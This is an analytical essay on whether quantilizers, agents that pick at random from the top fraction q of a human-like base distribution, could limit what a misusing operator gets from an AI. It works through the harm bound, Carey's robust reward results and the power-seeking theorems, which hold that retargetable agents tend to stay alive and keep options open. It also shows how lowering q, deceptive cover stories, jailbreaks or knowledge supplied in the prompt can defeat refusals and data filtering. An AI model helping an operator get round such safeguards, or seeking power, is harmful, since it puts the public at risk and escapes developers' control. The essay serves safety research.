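# Quantilization as a limit on what a misusing operator can do with an AI

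## What is a quantilizer, and how could one limit misuse?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from among its better options instead of searching for the best one. Its builder needs a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability, usually based on how likely a human would be to take that action in the same position. The builder also needs a utility function, which scores each action by how well it would serve the goal, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and picks one of those at random.

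Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is listed among the papers for the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). She had well-meaning users in mind. A small worked case makes it easier to consider whether the design would also restrain a user who means harm.

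### Ten trading plans

Taylor's example is an agent whose job is to make money on the stock market. Suppose it can choose from ten plans, with the following invented figures.

| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge trade that happens to crash the market | 1% | $200,000 | 10% |
| Trade on a careful earnings forecast | 4% | $60,000 | 40% |
| Buy neglected firms after long research | 5% | $50,000 | 50% |
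| Buy a hedged basket of shares | 10% | $40,000 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 20% | $30,000 | 0 |
| Mix shares and bonds | 20% | $20,000 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 15% | $10,000 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 10% | $0 | 0 |
| Follow a newspaper tip | 10% | −$10,000 | 0 |
| Borrow to buy a share at random | 5% | −$50,000 | 0 |

At q = 1 the agent purely imitates a human, choosing each plan as often as the human would, and earns about $19,000 on average. At q = 0.01 or below, only the top row remains, so the agent is a maximizer. It earns $200,000 and crashes the market every time. At q = 0.1 the top three rows remain, because their base probabilities of 1, 4 and 5 percent add up to 10 percent. Each plan is ten times as likely as at q = 1, the average profit is $69,000, and the chance of a crash is 10 percent.

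q measures probability, not the number of options. Three plans in ten survive a cut at q = 0.1 because humans seldom choose those three. If the cut falls partway through a plan's probability, the agent keeps only the part that fits. At q = 0.15, the hedged basket keeps half of its 10 percent, so the agent selects it with probability one third. An action that fully survives the cut gets its base probability divided by q, and no action can get more than that. The proven guarantees for quantilizers follow from this bound.

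### The problem Taylor wanted to solve

The case in the top row of the table is the reason for the design. The operator, meaning the person or group who gives the AI its goal, asked for profit but didn't say not to crash the market, which few people would think to add. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, an essay from 2026, gives the example of asking for a cup of coffee. The person asking doesn't have to rule out buying a plantation or tearing a cup out of a stranger's hands, because another human just knows. Nobody can write down all the restrictions, and a sufficiently inventive system will find the ones that are missing.

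A maximizer is a particularly bad choice for pursuing an incomplete goal, because it picks the highest-scoring action, and that action may well cause harm that the goal leaves out. Taylor proposes using what people usually do to supply some of the missing information. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces her work, gives the example of a system with the goal of curing cancer. It could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. If that plan has a very low probability in the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however well it scores. The same is true of seizing resources, which would help with almost any goal but which people given ordinary jobs rarely attempt.

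*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, uses an analogy to explain why this works. If a large heap of apples has one rotten apple in it, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. But a hard enough search for apples with some special property may turn up only bad ones.

Taylor also showed that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The tenfold limit is reached in the trading example, where the chance of a crash rose from 1 percent to 10 percent. She showed too that no other strategy that guarantees the same limit can achieve more utility.

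Part of the interest in quantilizers came from an older idea, satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. One problem with satisficing is that an agent can get a good-enough result by building a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer is less prone to this, because if humans in its position would hardly ever hand the job to a maximizer, it will hardly ever do so either.

MIRI conceded in its announcement of the design that a lot depends on how one specifies the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* likewise raises the question of where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. MIRI also conceded that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where everyday actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

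### A harmful goal, stated correctly

Suppose instead that the operator wants to do harm and says exactly what they want, and that the utility function captures it completely.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm, against the wishes of its developer. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. The two need different remedies, and a remedy for misalignment can do nothing to prevent misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

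Fixing misalignment may even make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI which reliably pursues its operators' goals will pursue malicious goals just as reliably, whereas a badly aligned AI would be little use to a would-be dictator, who could not count on it to carry out the plan. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they hold that this tradeoff depends on the technique, and that approaches to alignment which do not add to the risk are possible in principle.

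A quantilizer might limit misuse because it weakens the link between what the operator asks for and what the operator gets, whatever the request. Nobody appears to have argued in print for quantilizers as a defence against misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely instead on robustness, methods for controlling AI systems, and above all good governance. The argument therefore has to be built from quantilizer theory, which Taylor and others developed for an honest operator with an incomplete goal.

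A quantilizer's appeal is clearest in comparison with current defences. Shah and colleagues describe several: developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor use for signs of an attack, and restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Each of these has to tell bad requests or bad people from good ones, and fails when someone disguises a request well enough. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, exploit this weakness. Removing the dangerous capability from the model would avoid the problem, but Shah and colleagues report that this has so far been technically hard to achieve and may harm legitimate uses too much.

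A quantilizer draws an action from the top fraction q of the base distribution for every operator, without evaluating whether the operator's goal is good. A convincing cover story therefore gives a liar no advantage, because there is no refusal to overcome.

The limit applies to honest operators too. A medical researcher who wants the best available answer also gets a random draw from the top fraction of what humans might try. Taylor could accept this because, in her setting, the restraint protects the same person whose AI it makes less useful. In the misuse setting, it makes the AI less useful to every honest operator in order to restrain a few dishonest ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it restrains them.

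Using a quantilizer to limit misuse also assumes that the operator can set only the goal, and that someone they cannot overrule, presumably the developer, fixes the base distribution and q. Taylor's setting did not need this assumption because an honest operator has every reason to leave the safety mechanism alone, but a misusing operator would turn it off if they could. The design gives no protection if the operator can lower q to one in a million, or has stolen the model and can remove the random draw. Much of the danger that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe comes from people who control a very powerful AI outright, and who could therefore turn the quantilizer off.

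Even if the controls hold, a misusing operator changes the problem. In Taylor's setting, the goal has no particular connection with harm, so an action that scores well enough is most likely harmless. A misusing operator wants a harmful action, so their utility function ranks harmful actions at the top, which is where the agent draws from. Human habit, which made up for what an honest operator forgot to mention, now has to counteract what the operator asked for. The only protection is that few of the available actions were harmful to begin with, and that the agent must draw from a range wide enough to include many harmless ones.

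### What a cap at human competence could mean

Put loosely, the hope is that a quantilizer would limit a misusing operator to about what a skilled human could do. This combines two claims, only one of which is a theorem. MIRI's description of a quantilizer built on human actions as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer" encourages this hope.

The competence cap is the claim that the system's output is no better than what a skilled human would produce. The argument is that if every action on the list is one a human might take, then the chosen action is too, and the system cannot come up with something that no human could have thought of.

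Taylor showed that, for any measure of harm that is never negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This harm bound only compares two averages, so it holds regardless of how skilled the source of the base distribution is.

The harm bound can hold when the competence cap fails, and vice versa. Suppose the base distribution covers everything a person might type, including a plan far beyond any human expert, which a person could produce only by luck, with a probability of one in a trillion. A 0.01-quantilizer will choose that plan with a probability of at most one in ten billion per draw, so the harm bound holds. The competence cap, read strictly, is false because the quantilizer can still choose a superhuman plan, so at best the cap holds nearly all of the time.

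Even if a competence cap holds an AI to the level of a skilled human, it adds little safety at tasks where skilled humans do terrible damage. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they regard such systems as able to contribute to severe harm. A cap at the level of the best human experts would therefore allow much of what they are trying to guard against. They add that merely automating current human abilities, at much greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything humans accomplish.

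The important question about a misusing operator is how much the AI helps them. Uplift measures this as the rise in an operator's chance of success with the AI, compared with the same operator's chance without it. The comparison has to be with the same operator because a given system can help one person a great deal and another not at all.

A system whose competence is capped at a specialist's level can still make a novice much more dangerous. For example, a harmful task might need a rare skill, so that a specialist who attempts it succeeds one time in five and a novice one time in a thousand. If both use a system that performs exactly at the specialist's level, and the novice can carry out whatever it proposes, the novice's chance of success rises from 0.1 percent to about 20 percent, a 200-fold increase. The specialist gains little or nothing on any single attempt.

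The harm bound can give stronger protection than this. Suppose that the base distribution covers what people in general do at work, and that an action drawn from it accomplishes the harmful task one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer then succeeds at most one time in ten thousand. The novice would do better alone, and so gains almost nothing by asking it for a single action. But this protection depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, and the success rate would not be that low if the base distribution covered people who are attempting the task.

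## What does the mathematical guarantee promise when the operator's goal is harmful?

The harm bound has a short proof that depends on how a quantilizer picks its action, not on what the operator wants, so the bound holds for misusing and honest operators alike. With an honest operator, the agent may never come near the limit on harm, but an operator who asks for the harm itself can make it reach that limit.

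### From one action to the whole bound

D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. As in the trading example, an action entirely above the cut has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and an action below the cut has Q(a) = 0.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that an action straddling the cut never gets more than D(a)/q either, because the base probabilities of that action and everything above it add up to at least q. So for every action,

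Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now take any measure of harm, and let c(a) be the expected harm of action a. As long as c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it leaves the inequality pointing the same way:

Q(a) × c(a) ≤ D(a) × c(a)/q.

Summing this inequality over all the actions gives the bound that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

The proof requires harm to be non-negative. Suppose someone measures harm minus benefit, and the base distribution consists of one action with a harm of 10 and another with a benefit of 10, each with probability one half. The average is zero, so the bound, which is 1/q times the average, is also zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer whose utility function favours the harmful action picks it every time, for an expected harm of 10. The bound fails because the benefit of one action cancelled the harm of the other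 in the average. Anyone relying on the bound therefore has to count harms without subtracting benefits.

### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best possible agent under this kind of limit. A designer who doesn't know which harms they have forgotten may want the bound to hold for every non-negative measure of harm at once. Their agent then can't give any action a probability above D(a)/q. If it did, and that action alone caused some harm, the agent would cause that harm more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

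Each action therefore has a maximum probability. The designer gets the most utility by giving the best action its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. This happens when the base probabilities of these actions add up to q, and the resulting agent is a quantilizer. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes the theorem by saying that if all we know about the true cost is that a base policy keeps its expected value within bounds, no method beats quantilization for optimizing reward under a limit on worst-case expected cost.

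Other ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack this protection. For example, an agent could pick the action with the highest weighted sum of score and human-likeness. It would take that action with certainty, so if a human would take it one time in a million, the agent is a million times as likely to take it. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuum, each single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

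*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of agents that maximize their average score minus a penalty for straying from the base distribution. If the penalty grows with the largest ratio of Q(a) to D(a), the best agent is a quantilizer. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio, the best agent multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of the action's score.

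This difference favours the quantilizer when the concern is misuse. An operator who writes the utility function could multiply every score by a thousand, and the exponential would then far outweigh the base distribution. A quantilizer with a fixed q uses only the order of the scores, so scaling them up changes nothing. But the developer has to fix q directly, because a q derived from a penalty also depends on the scores, and the operator could lower it by scaling them up.

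### When the operator asks for the harm

To apply the bound to misuse, let the cost of an action be 1 if it accomplishes the harmful task and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of success. An action drawn from the base distribution succeeds with probability h, the base rate of harm. The harm bound limits the quantilizer's probability of success to h/q.

A misusing operator can reach that limit. Their utility function scores actions by whether they would accomplish the task, so every successful action in the base distribution goes to the top of the ranking. Together these actions have a base probability of h. If h is smaller than q, they all survive the cut and each becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, while the rest of the kept fraction consists of failures. If h is equal to q or larger, the successes fill the whole kept fraction and the agent can't fail. So the probability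 of success is

min(1, h/q).

| Base rate of harm h | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,000,000) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 1 in 10 | certain | certain |

These are the odds for a single draw, and they get worse if the operator can keep asking.

The top row looks like real protection. In the bottom row, a 0.01-quantilizer is as dangerous as a maximizer for this one task, even though it still chooses at random. So we can't judge safety from q without knowing h. To keep the chance of success at or below a target t, a developer needs q to be at least h/t. If h is 1 in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 1,000, q = 0.1 is enough. If h is 1 in 100, the same target would require q = 10, which is impossible, because even pure imitation succeeds one time in a hundred.

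The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that each action either works or doesn't, and that the system can tell which. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the base distribution consists of serious attempts at the task, each with a 1 percent chance of working, so h is again 1 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps all the attempts and succeeds 1 percent of the time, as in the table. A 0.001-quantilizer also succeeds 1 percent of the time, where the table has 10 percent, because the tenth of the attempts it keeps are no better than the rest. Selection can't produce a plan with better odds than the best one available. A system that is bad at predicting which plans work will also fall short of h/q.

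### The same limit with an honest goal

Suppose h is again 1 in 10,000 and q is 0.01, but the operator is honest and has a goal that doesn't account for the harm. If the harmful actions score best, the chance of harm is 1 in 100, the same as under misuse. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the kept fraction contains harmful actions at the same rate as the base distribution, so the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. If the harmful actions score too low to be in the kept fraction, the agent never picks them.

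In the trading example, the chance of a market crash reached the limit only because the plan that caused it also earned the most. If that plan had lost money, a 0.1-quantilizer would never have chosen it. Taylor's proof allows for the worst case because an honest operator doesn't know which plans cause harms that the utility function leaves out. We should expect the worst case with a misusing operator, because they choose a utility function that scores harmful plans highly.

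When the utility function measures harm, the optimality theorem implies that a quantilizer does at least as much harm as any other agent that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as pure imitation would. A misusing operator would therefore pick the quantilizer from among these agents. Pure imitation also respects the limit, but it succeeds at the harmful task only a fraction h of the time. The upper bound of h/q on the quantilizer's success rate also applies to every other agent under the limit.

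### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey asked how far the guarantee depends on the hidden part of the goal being only a cost. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, the designer gives the agent an explicit reward U and a distribution D of human demonstrations. An implicit reward I covers everything the designer wanted but didn't write down, and an action's true performance is U + I. The agent doesn't know I, so it looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance across all the forms I might take.

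With no restriction on I, no strategy can guarantee anything. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are k-adequate, which means that the hidden reward averages at least −k across them. On this assumption, a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must still show it in their behaviour. For example, a trader may forget to say "don't crash the market", but should not regularly crash it themselves. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can get.

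Suppose first that the part of the reward the designer left out has a ceiling, c. Quantilizing then gives the best guarantee, which is that the agent's performance is at least its average explicit reward, minus k/q, minus c(1−q)/q. Taylor's original theorem is the case c = 0, where nothing the designer left out can count in an action's favour, so only k/q is subtracted.

A higher ceiling c weakens the guarantee. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 if c = 0, but it can reach 28 if c = 2. For example, one action might have a base probability of 10 percent and a hidden loss of 28, while every other action has a hidden gain of 2. The demonstrations then average −1, which is adequate. But if the bad action has the highest explicit reward, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it every time.

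Now suppose the hidden reward instead has a minimum of −c and no upper limit. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest explicit reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the demonstrators' average explicit reward minus k. Carey's argument shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two, so there is no reason to quantilize. A designer should maximize if they can tolerate the worst outcome, and imitate otherwise.

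If the hidden reward has no upper or lower bound, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other agent takes some action more often than the humans do and another less often. The hidden reward could assign an enormous loss to the first action and an enormous gain to the second, so that the two cancel out in the demonstrations but leave the agent with a net loss.

### Which assumptions survive a hostile operator

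Misuse falls under the ceiling case. If harm means success at a particular task, harm is never negative, so the hidden reward can't rise above zero. The hidden reward also has a floor, since no catastrophe is infinitely bad. But a maximizer's guarantee would then be its explicit reward minus the full harm of the catastrophe, which would be of little use.

The cap on each action's probability still holds when the operator's goal is harmful. The operator can write any utility function, lie about its purpose, or replace it before the next request, and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely on a given draw as it is under the base distribution. The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps control of the design and the system implements the quantilizer accurately. Even Carey's experiments could only approximate a quantilizer from samples of human play.

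Adequacy is harder to justify, because Carey's argument for it appeals to a good teacher, and a misusing operator is not one. If the operator supplies the demonstrations, they can make k as large as they like. If the developer supplies them, adequacy becomes the factual claim that people in the base distribution rarely succeed at the harmful task. In that case k is h multiplied by the damage from one success, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of h.

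Carey's theorems put a lower limit on U + I, where U is the agent's explicit reward, so they count explicit reward as a benefit. That assumption fails when the operator is hostile, because U then measures progress towards the harm, and only the operator wants a guarantee of high U. For everyone else, only the half of the theorem that limits the cost is useful.

### Anyone can redirect a quantilizer

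*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies how an agent's choices change when someone changes its parameters, such as its utility function. Roughly, the paper calls a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, rearranging the parameters makes it favour the second.

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest illustration is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes: the player dies to a nearby ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer chooses death under two of them and fruit under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same two-to-one tendency holds for many agents that optimize less hard, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every outcome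 the same probability. At q = 0.5, such a quantilizer picks its top outcome two times in three and its second choice one time in three, so it is more likely to choose death than fruit only when death ranks first.

According to power-seeking theorems, most utility functions will push a retargetable agent to stay alive and keep its options open, because doing so makes more outcomes reachable. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI poses an existential risk. The argument about misuse doesn't depend on the answer, because it needs only the premise that giving the agent a new utility function changes what it pursues.

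Turner and Tadepalli's proof doesn't cover the quantilizers in Taylor's proposal, whose base distribution isn't uniform. Suppose death has a base probability of 1 percent and the two fruits share the rest. At q = 0.5, the player dies at most 2 percent of the time, even if the utility function ranks death highest, so no utility function can make this agent favour death over fruit. A base distribution can therefore make an outcome very unlikely, and this is a quantilizer's only defence against a harmful goal.

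That defence depends entirely on how rare success is. Suppose a fraction g of the base distribution would accomplish an honest operator's task, and the operator's utility function correctly identifies those actions. The chance of success is then min(1, g/q), by the same reasoning that gives min(1, h/q) for the harm. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer always accomplishes a useful task that one action in a hundred would accomplish, but it accomplishes a harmful task with h at one in a million only once in 10,000 attempts.

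If only one action in a million would achieve a medical discovery, a researcher who asks for it has the same odds of getting it as an operator who asks for an equally rare harm. When a harmful action and a beneficial one have equal base probabilities, swapping their utilities swaps the agent's chances of picking them. Lowering q to help the researcher therefore raises the attacker's odds by the same factor.

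The limit restricts operators more tightly the rarer the behaviour they want is in the base distribution, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. It therefore protects against misuse to the extent that the harms it is meant to prevent are much rarer in that distribution than the legitimate services the AI is sold to provide.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that algorithms often impress us because we can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. Pure imitation, at q = 1, supports this by showing the opposite case. The utility function then has no effect, so nobody can aim the agent at any goal, harmful or useful.

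### When ordinary actions are already costly

A small h makes the top row of the table reassuring. MIRI conceded that quantilization has trouble with ordinary actions whose expected utility is very high or very low, and this weakness bears on h. Many everyday actions could be like this. Somebody who leaves home a minute late may cause or prevent a fatal accident and never find out. Across many people the good and bad effects may roughly cancel, but a system good enough at prediction could tell them apart in advance.

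With an honest operator, the danger is that a quantilizer keeps the harms of ordinary actions but loses the benefits that offset them. Suppose ordinary actions can have hidden benefits of up to 1,000, and their hidden effects average a net loss of 1. At q = 0.01, Carey's formula gives a worst-case expected loss of 99,100. Only 100 of that comes from multiplying the average loss by 1/q, and the rest comes from benefits the quantilizer might fail to reproduce.

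When the operator is misusing the system, h has to include accidents, because the utility function ranks actions by their consequences, whatever the people who usually take them intend. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 would set off a particular disaster in a way no person could predict. If the system can predict it, a 0.001-quantilizer picks such an action one time in ten. An estimate of h based on how often people deliberately cause that disaster would then be far too low. This is less of a problem for tasks that need a rare skill, since hardly anyone accomplishes them by accident.

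## What if the human actions being imitated are already harmful?

The harm bound limits a quantilizer's expected harm only relative to that of the people it imitates. If those people are doing ordinary work, a hundred times their expected harm may still be very little. But if they are trying to carry out a harmful task the operator has asked for, the base distribution consists largely of attempts at harm, and a limit of a hundred times their expected harm gives no reassurance.

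This is the most serious objection to using quantilizers against misuse. A developer can't avoid it simply by choosing a peaceful base distribution, because a useful system has to respond to requests. Suppose someone wants a contract translated and the system draws from everything people do at work. If one action in 100,000 is a decent translation of that contract, a 0.01-quantilizer will produce one only once in a thousand draws. Sampling from what people do when asked for a translation would work far better. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from models of human behaviour, does this by writing the task into the model's prompt.

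But the operator makes the request, so one who asks for harm changes the base distribution as well as the ranking, and can raise h before the quantilizer ranks any actions.

### How asking for the harm raises the base rate

Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose one in a million of the things people do at work accomplishes a harmful task that needs a rare skill. Among people asked to do that task, suppose 95 percent refuse, 4.9 percent try and fail, and 0.1 percent succeed, so h is one in a thousand. Among only the 5 percent who accept, one in fifty succeeds.

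| Base distribution | h | Success at q = 0.1 | Success at q = 0.01 | Success is certain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people do at work in general | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | q = 0.000001 |
| What people do when asked for this task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | q = 0.001 |
| What people do once they have accepted it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | certain | q = 0.02 |

The last column gives the value of q at which h/q reaches 1. At that value and below, the harm bound is still true, but it doesn't limit how often the system can succeed. For people in general, this happens only when q falls to one in a million. For people who have accepted the task, it happens at q = 0.02, and if half of them succeeded, it would happen at q = 0.5.

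A developer could end up in the bottom row's situation without meaning to. People who turn down a task seldom write about how to do it, so records of how people carry it out probably come mostly from those who agreed to do it.

*When to use quantilization*, a post about Carey's robust reward problem, rules this case out by assuming that teachers don't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. People who attempt a harmful task violate that assumption each time they succeed. MIRI announced quantilizers as an "error-tolerant" framework, but a misusing operator who states the goal correctly hasn't made an error.

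### Why refusals stop helping

If 95 percent of people refuse, a system that imitates them also refuses most of the time at q = 1. But refusing does nothing for the operator's goal, so the operator's utility function ranks refusals last, and lowering q removes them first.

| q | Refuses | Tries and fails | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
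| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps all the attempts, which make up 5 percent of the base distribution, and fills the other half of its quota with refusals. At q = 0.05, the attempts alone fill the quota, so the quantilizer acts like a random person who has accepted the task. At any smaller q, it does better than that person.

An operator might prefer a refusal to a botched attempt that attracts attention, and so rank failures last. At q = 0.01 the agent would then refuse 90 percent of the time, but it would still succeed 10 percent of the time, because the success rate depends only on where the successes rank. These figures assume that the agent can tell in advance which attempts will work. If it can't, its success rate stays at 2 percent however small q gets.

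Refusals can still give protection if enough people refuse. Suppose only one person in a thousand would accept the task, and one in fifty of those would succeed, as before. Then h is 1 in 50,000. Even if refusals rank below every other response, a 0.01-quantilizer refuses at least 90 percent of the time and succeeds once in 500 draws. So the case for quantilizers is strongest for tasks that almost everyone would find abhorrent, provided the people in the base distribution know what they are being asked to do.

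The heap of apples from *Embedded Agency* shows how a hostile ranking raises the risk. If one apple in a heap of a thousand is rotten, a blind pick is almost certainly fine. But a misusing operator wants the rotten apple, so they sort the heap with the most rotten at the top. A random pick from the top hundred then has a one in a hundred chance of finding it, and a random pick from the top ten has a one in ten chance. The operator's request can also change which apples are in the heap. If they come from people who set out to collect rotten ones, even a blind pick is likely to be rotten.

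### Falling back on the competence cap

A defender of quantilizers could concede all this and reply that the system still only does what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly concludes that quantilizers in general are probably about as safe as a human but add little power.

The cap adds little protection against harms that no human has ever managed, because h is close to zero for those harms and the harm bound already covers them. Protection from the cap would matter for harms that some people can accomplish, but the cap allows those. In the refusal example, every action that the 0.001-quantilizer takes is one that some person took. Yet it always succeeds, whereas 49 in 50 of the people who accept the task fail. It is therefore only as safe as the one person in a thousand who accepts and succeeds.

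This reply also replaces the theorem with a factual claim about how good the best human attempts are and how much they would help the particular operator who asks. A commenter on the same post takes the narrower view that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, in cases where the imitated behaviour is safe and the task doesn't demand much selection. Misuse fails the first condition, and a harmful task that needs a rare skill fails the second as well.

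### Sampling only from well-meaning people

Another reply is to keep the harm bound but imitate better people. For example, the prompt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the model as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, then introduces a description of how that person intends to do it.

This wording stipulates that the person wants to accomplish the task, so when the task is openly harmful, it excludes everybody who would refuse. Few good people remain, and those who do may have misunderstood what the task is for or may believe that the harm is justified. The post admits that the model might instead sample someone who isn't so good but thinks they are, and who would satisfy the prompt just as well.

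The developer could instead ask what a good person does when someone requests the task. If one good person in a thousand accepts and one in fifty of those succeeds, a 0.01-quantilizer's success rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 500. But the operator can now gain by lying. Perhaps 95 percent of good people would agree to help if told a convincing story about a legitimate purpose. If one in fifty of them succeeds, h is 1.9 percent, and the 0.01-quantilizer succeeds every time.

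A cover story is useless against a quantilizer only if the base distribution doesn't depend on how the operator describes the task. If the protection relies on people refusing harmful tasks, the operator can weaken it by describing the task in a way that would deceive those people.

Learning to imitate good people adds a further risk. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that must stay close to a base policy that models a trustworthy person. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs the hypotheses about that person that fit the evidence so far, has to give meaningful probability to actions the person would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The paper studies a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but a quantilizer that uses the same base policy has the same flaw. If good people would never carry out the harmful task and the imitator gives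 it a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may carry it out one time in a hundred.

### Removing harmful actions altogether

The most direct response is to remove the harmful actions from the base distribution. Their probability is then zero, and it stays zero when the quantilizer divides it by q, so the quantilizer can't choose them at any q.

This works, but the random draw contributes nothing, because a maximizer choosing from the same shortened list couldn't take the deleted actions either. The quantilizer helps when the deletion is incomplete. Suppose a developer deletes 99 percent of the successful actions in the refusal example, so that h falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A maximizer will still find one of the remaining actions every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer will pick one only about once in 1,000 draws, compared with once in 10 before the deletion.

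When the base distribution comes from a language model, there is no list of actions to edit. The nearest equivalent is to filter the pretraining data, the text the model learns from, so that the model isn't trained on dangerous material. Filtering can't reduce the probability of dangerous outputs to zero, because a language model gives every string of words at least a tiny probability. At best it makes h very small.

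Filtering also acts on a different part of h than sampling good people does. It makes attempts that would have succeeded fail, because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to refuse.

### What filtering has achieved so far

Experiments on filtering have used ordinary language models, not quantilizers, but they show how far a developer can lower h in this way. In the largest public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Their strict filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage they also tried a milder version, where a trained classifier read the documents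 caught by the list and let harmless ones back in.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent, so they made a version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and filtering did not appear to weaken their general abilities.

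The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed. The safeguards that developers add after pretraining could withstand less than a tenth as much.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a weaker result from Anthropic. Their filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so they count this as cutting the model's advantage over guessing by a third. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. Test scores don't translate directly into h, but if h also fell by a third, a quantilizer that used to succeed 10 percent of the time would still succeed almost 7 percent of the time.

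Filtering training data works better when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, the equivalent was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

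That trend is encouraging, but all of these models with a published size are small, and a larger model might be better at working out what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. GPT-2, an early language model, is a mild precedent. Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. They also point out that their labels identify text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.

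### Getting the knowledge back in

A misusing operator can supply knowledge that the model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered well. The operator's request is part of what determines a quantilizer's base distribution, so an operator who supplies the missing knowledge raises h again without touching the model or changing q. O'Brien and colleagues note that an operator who can look the information up may not need the model much. But that applies less to someone who can find a technical document and can't use it.

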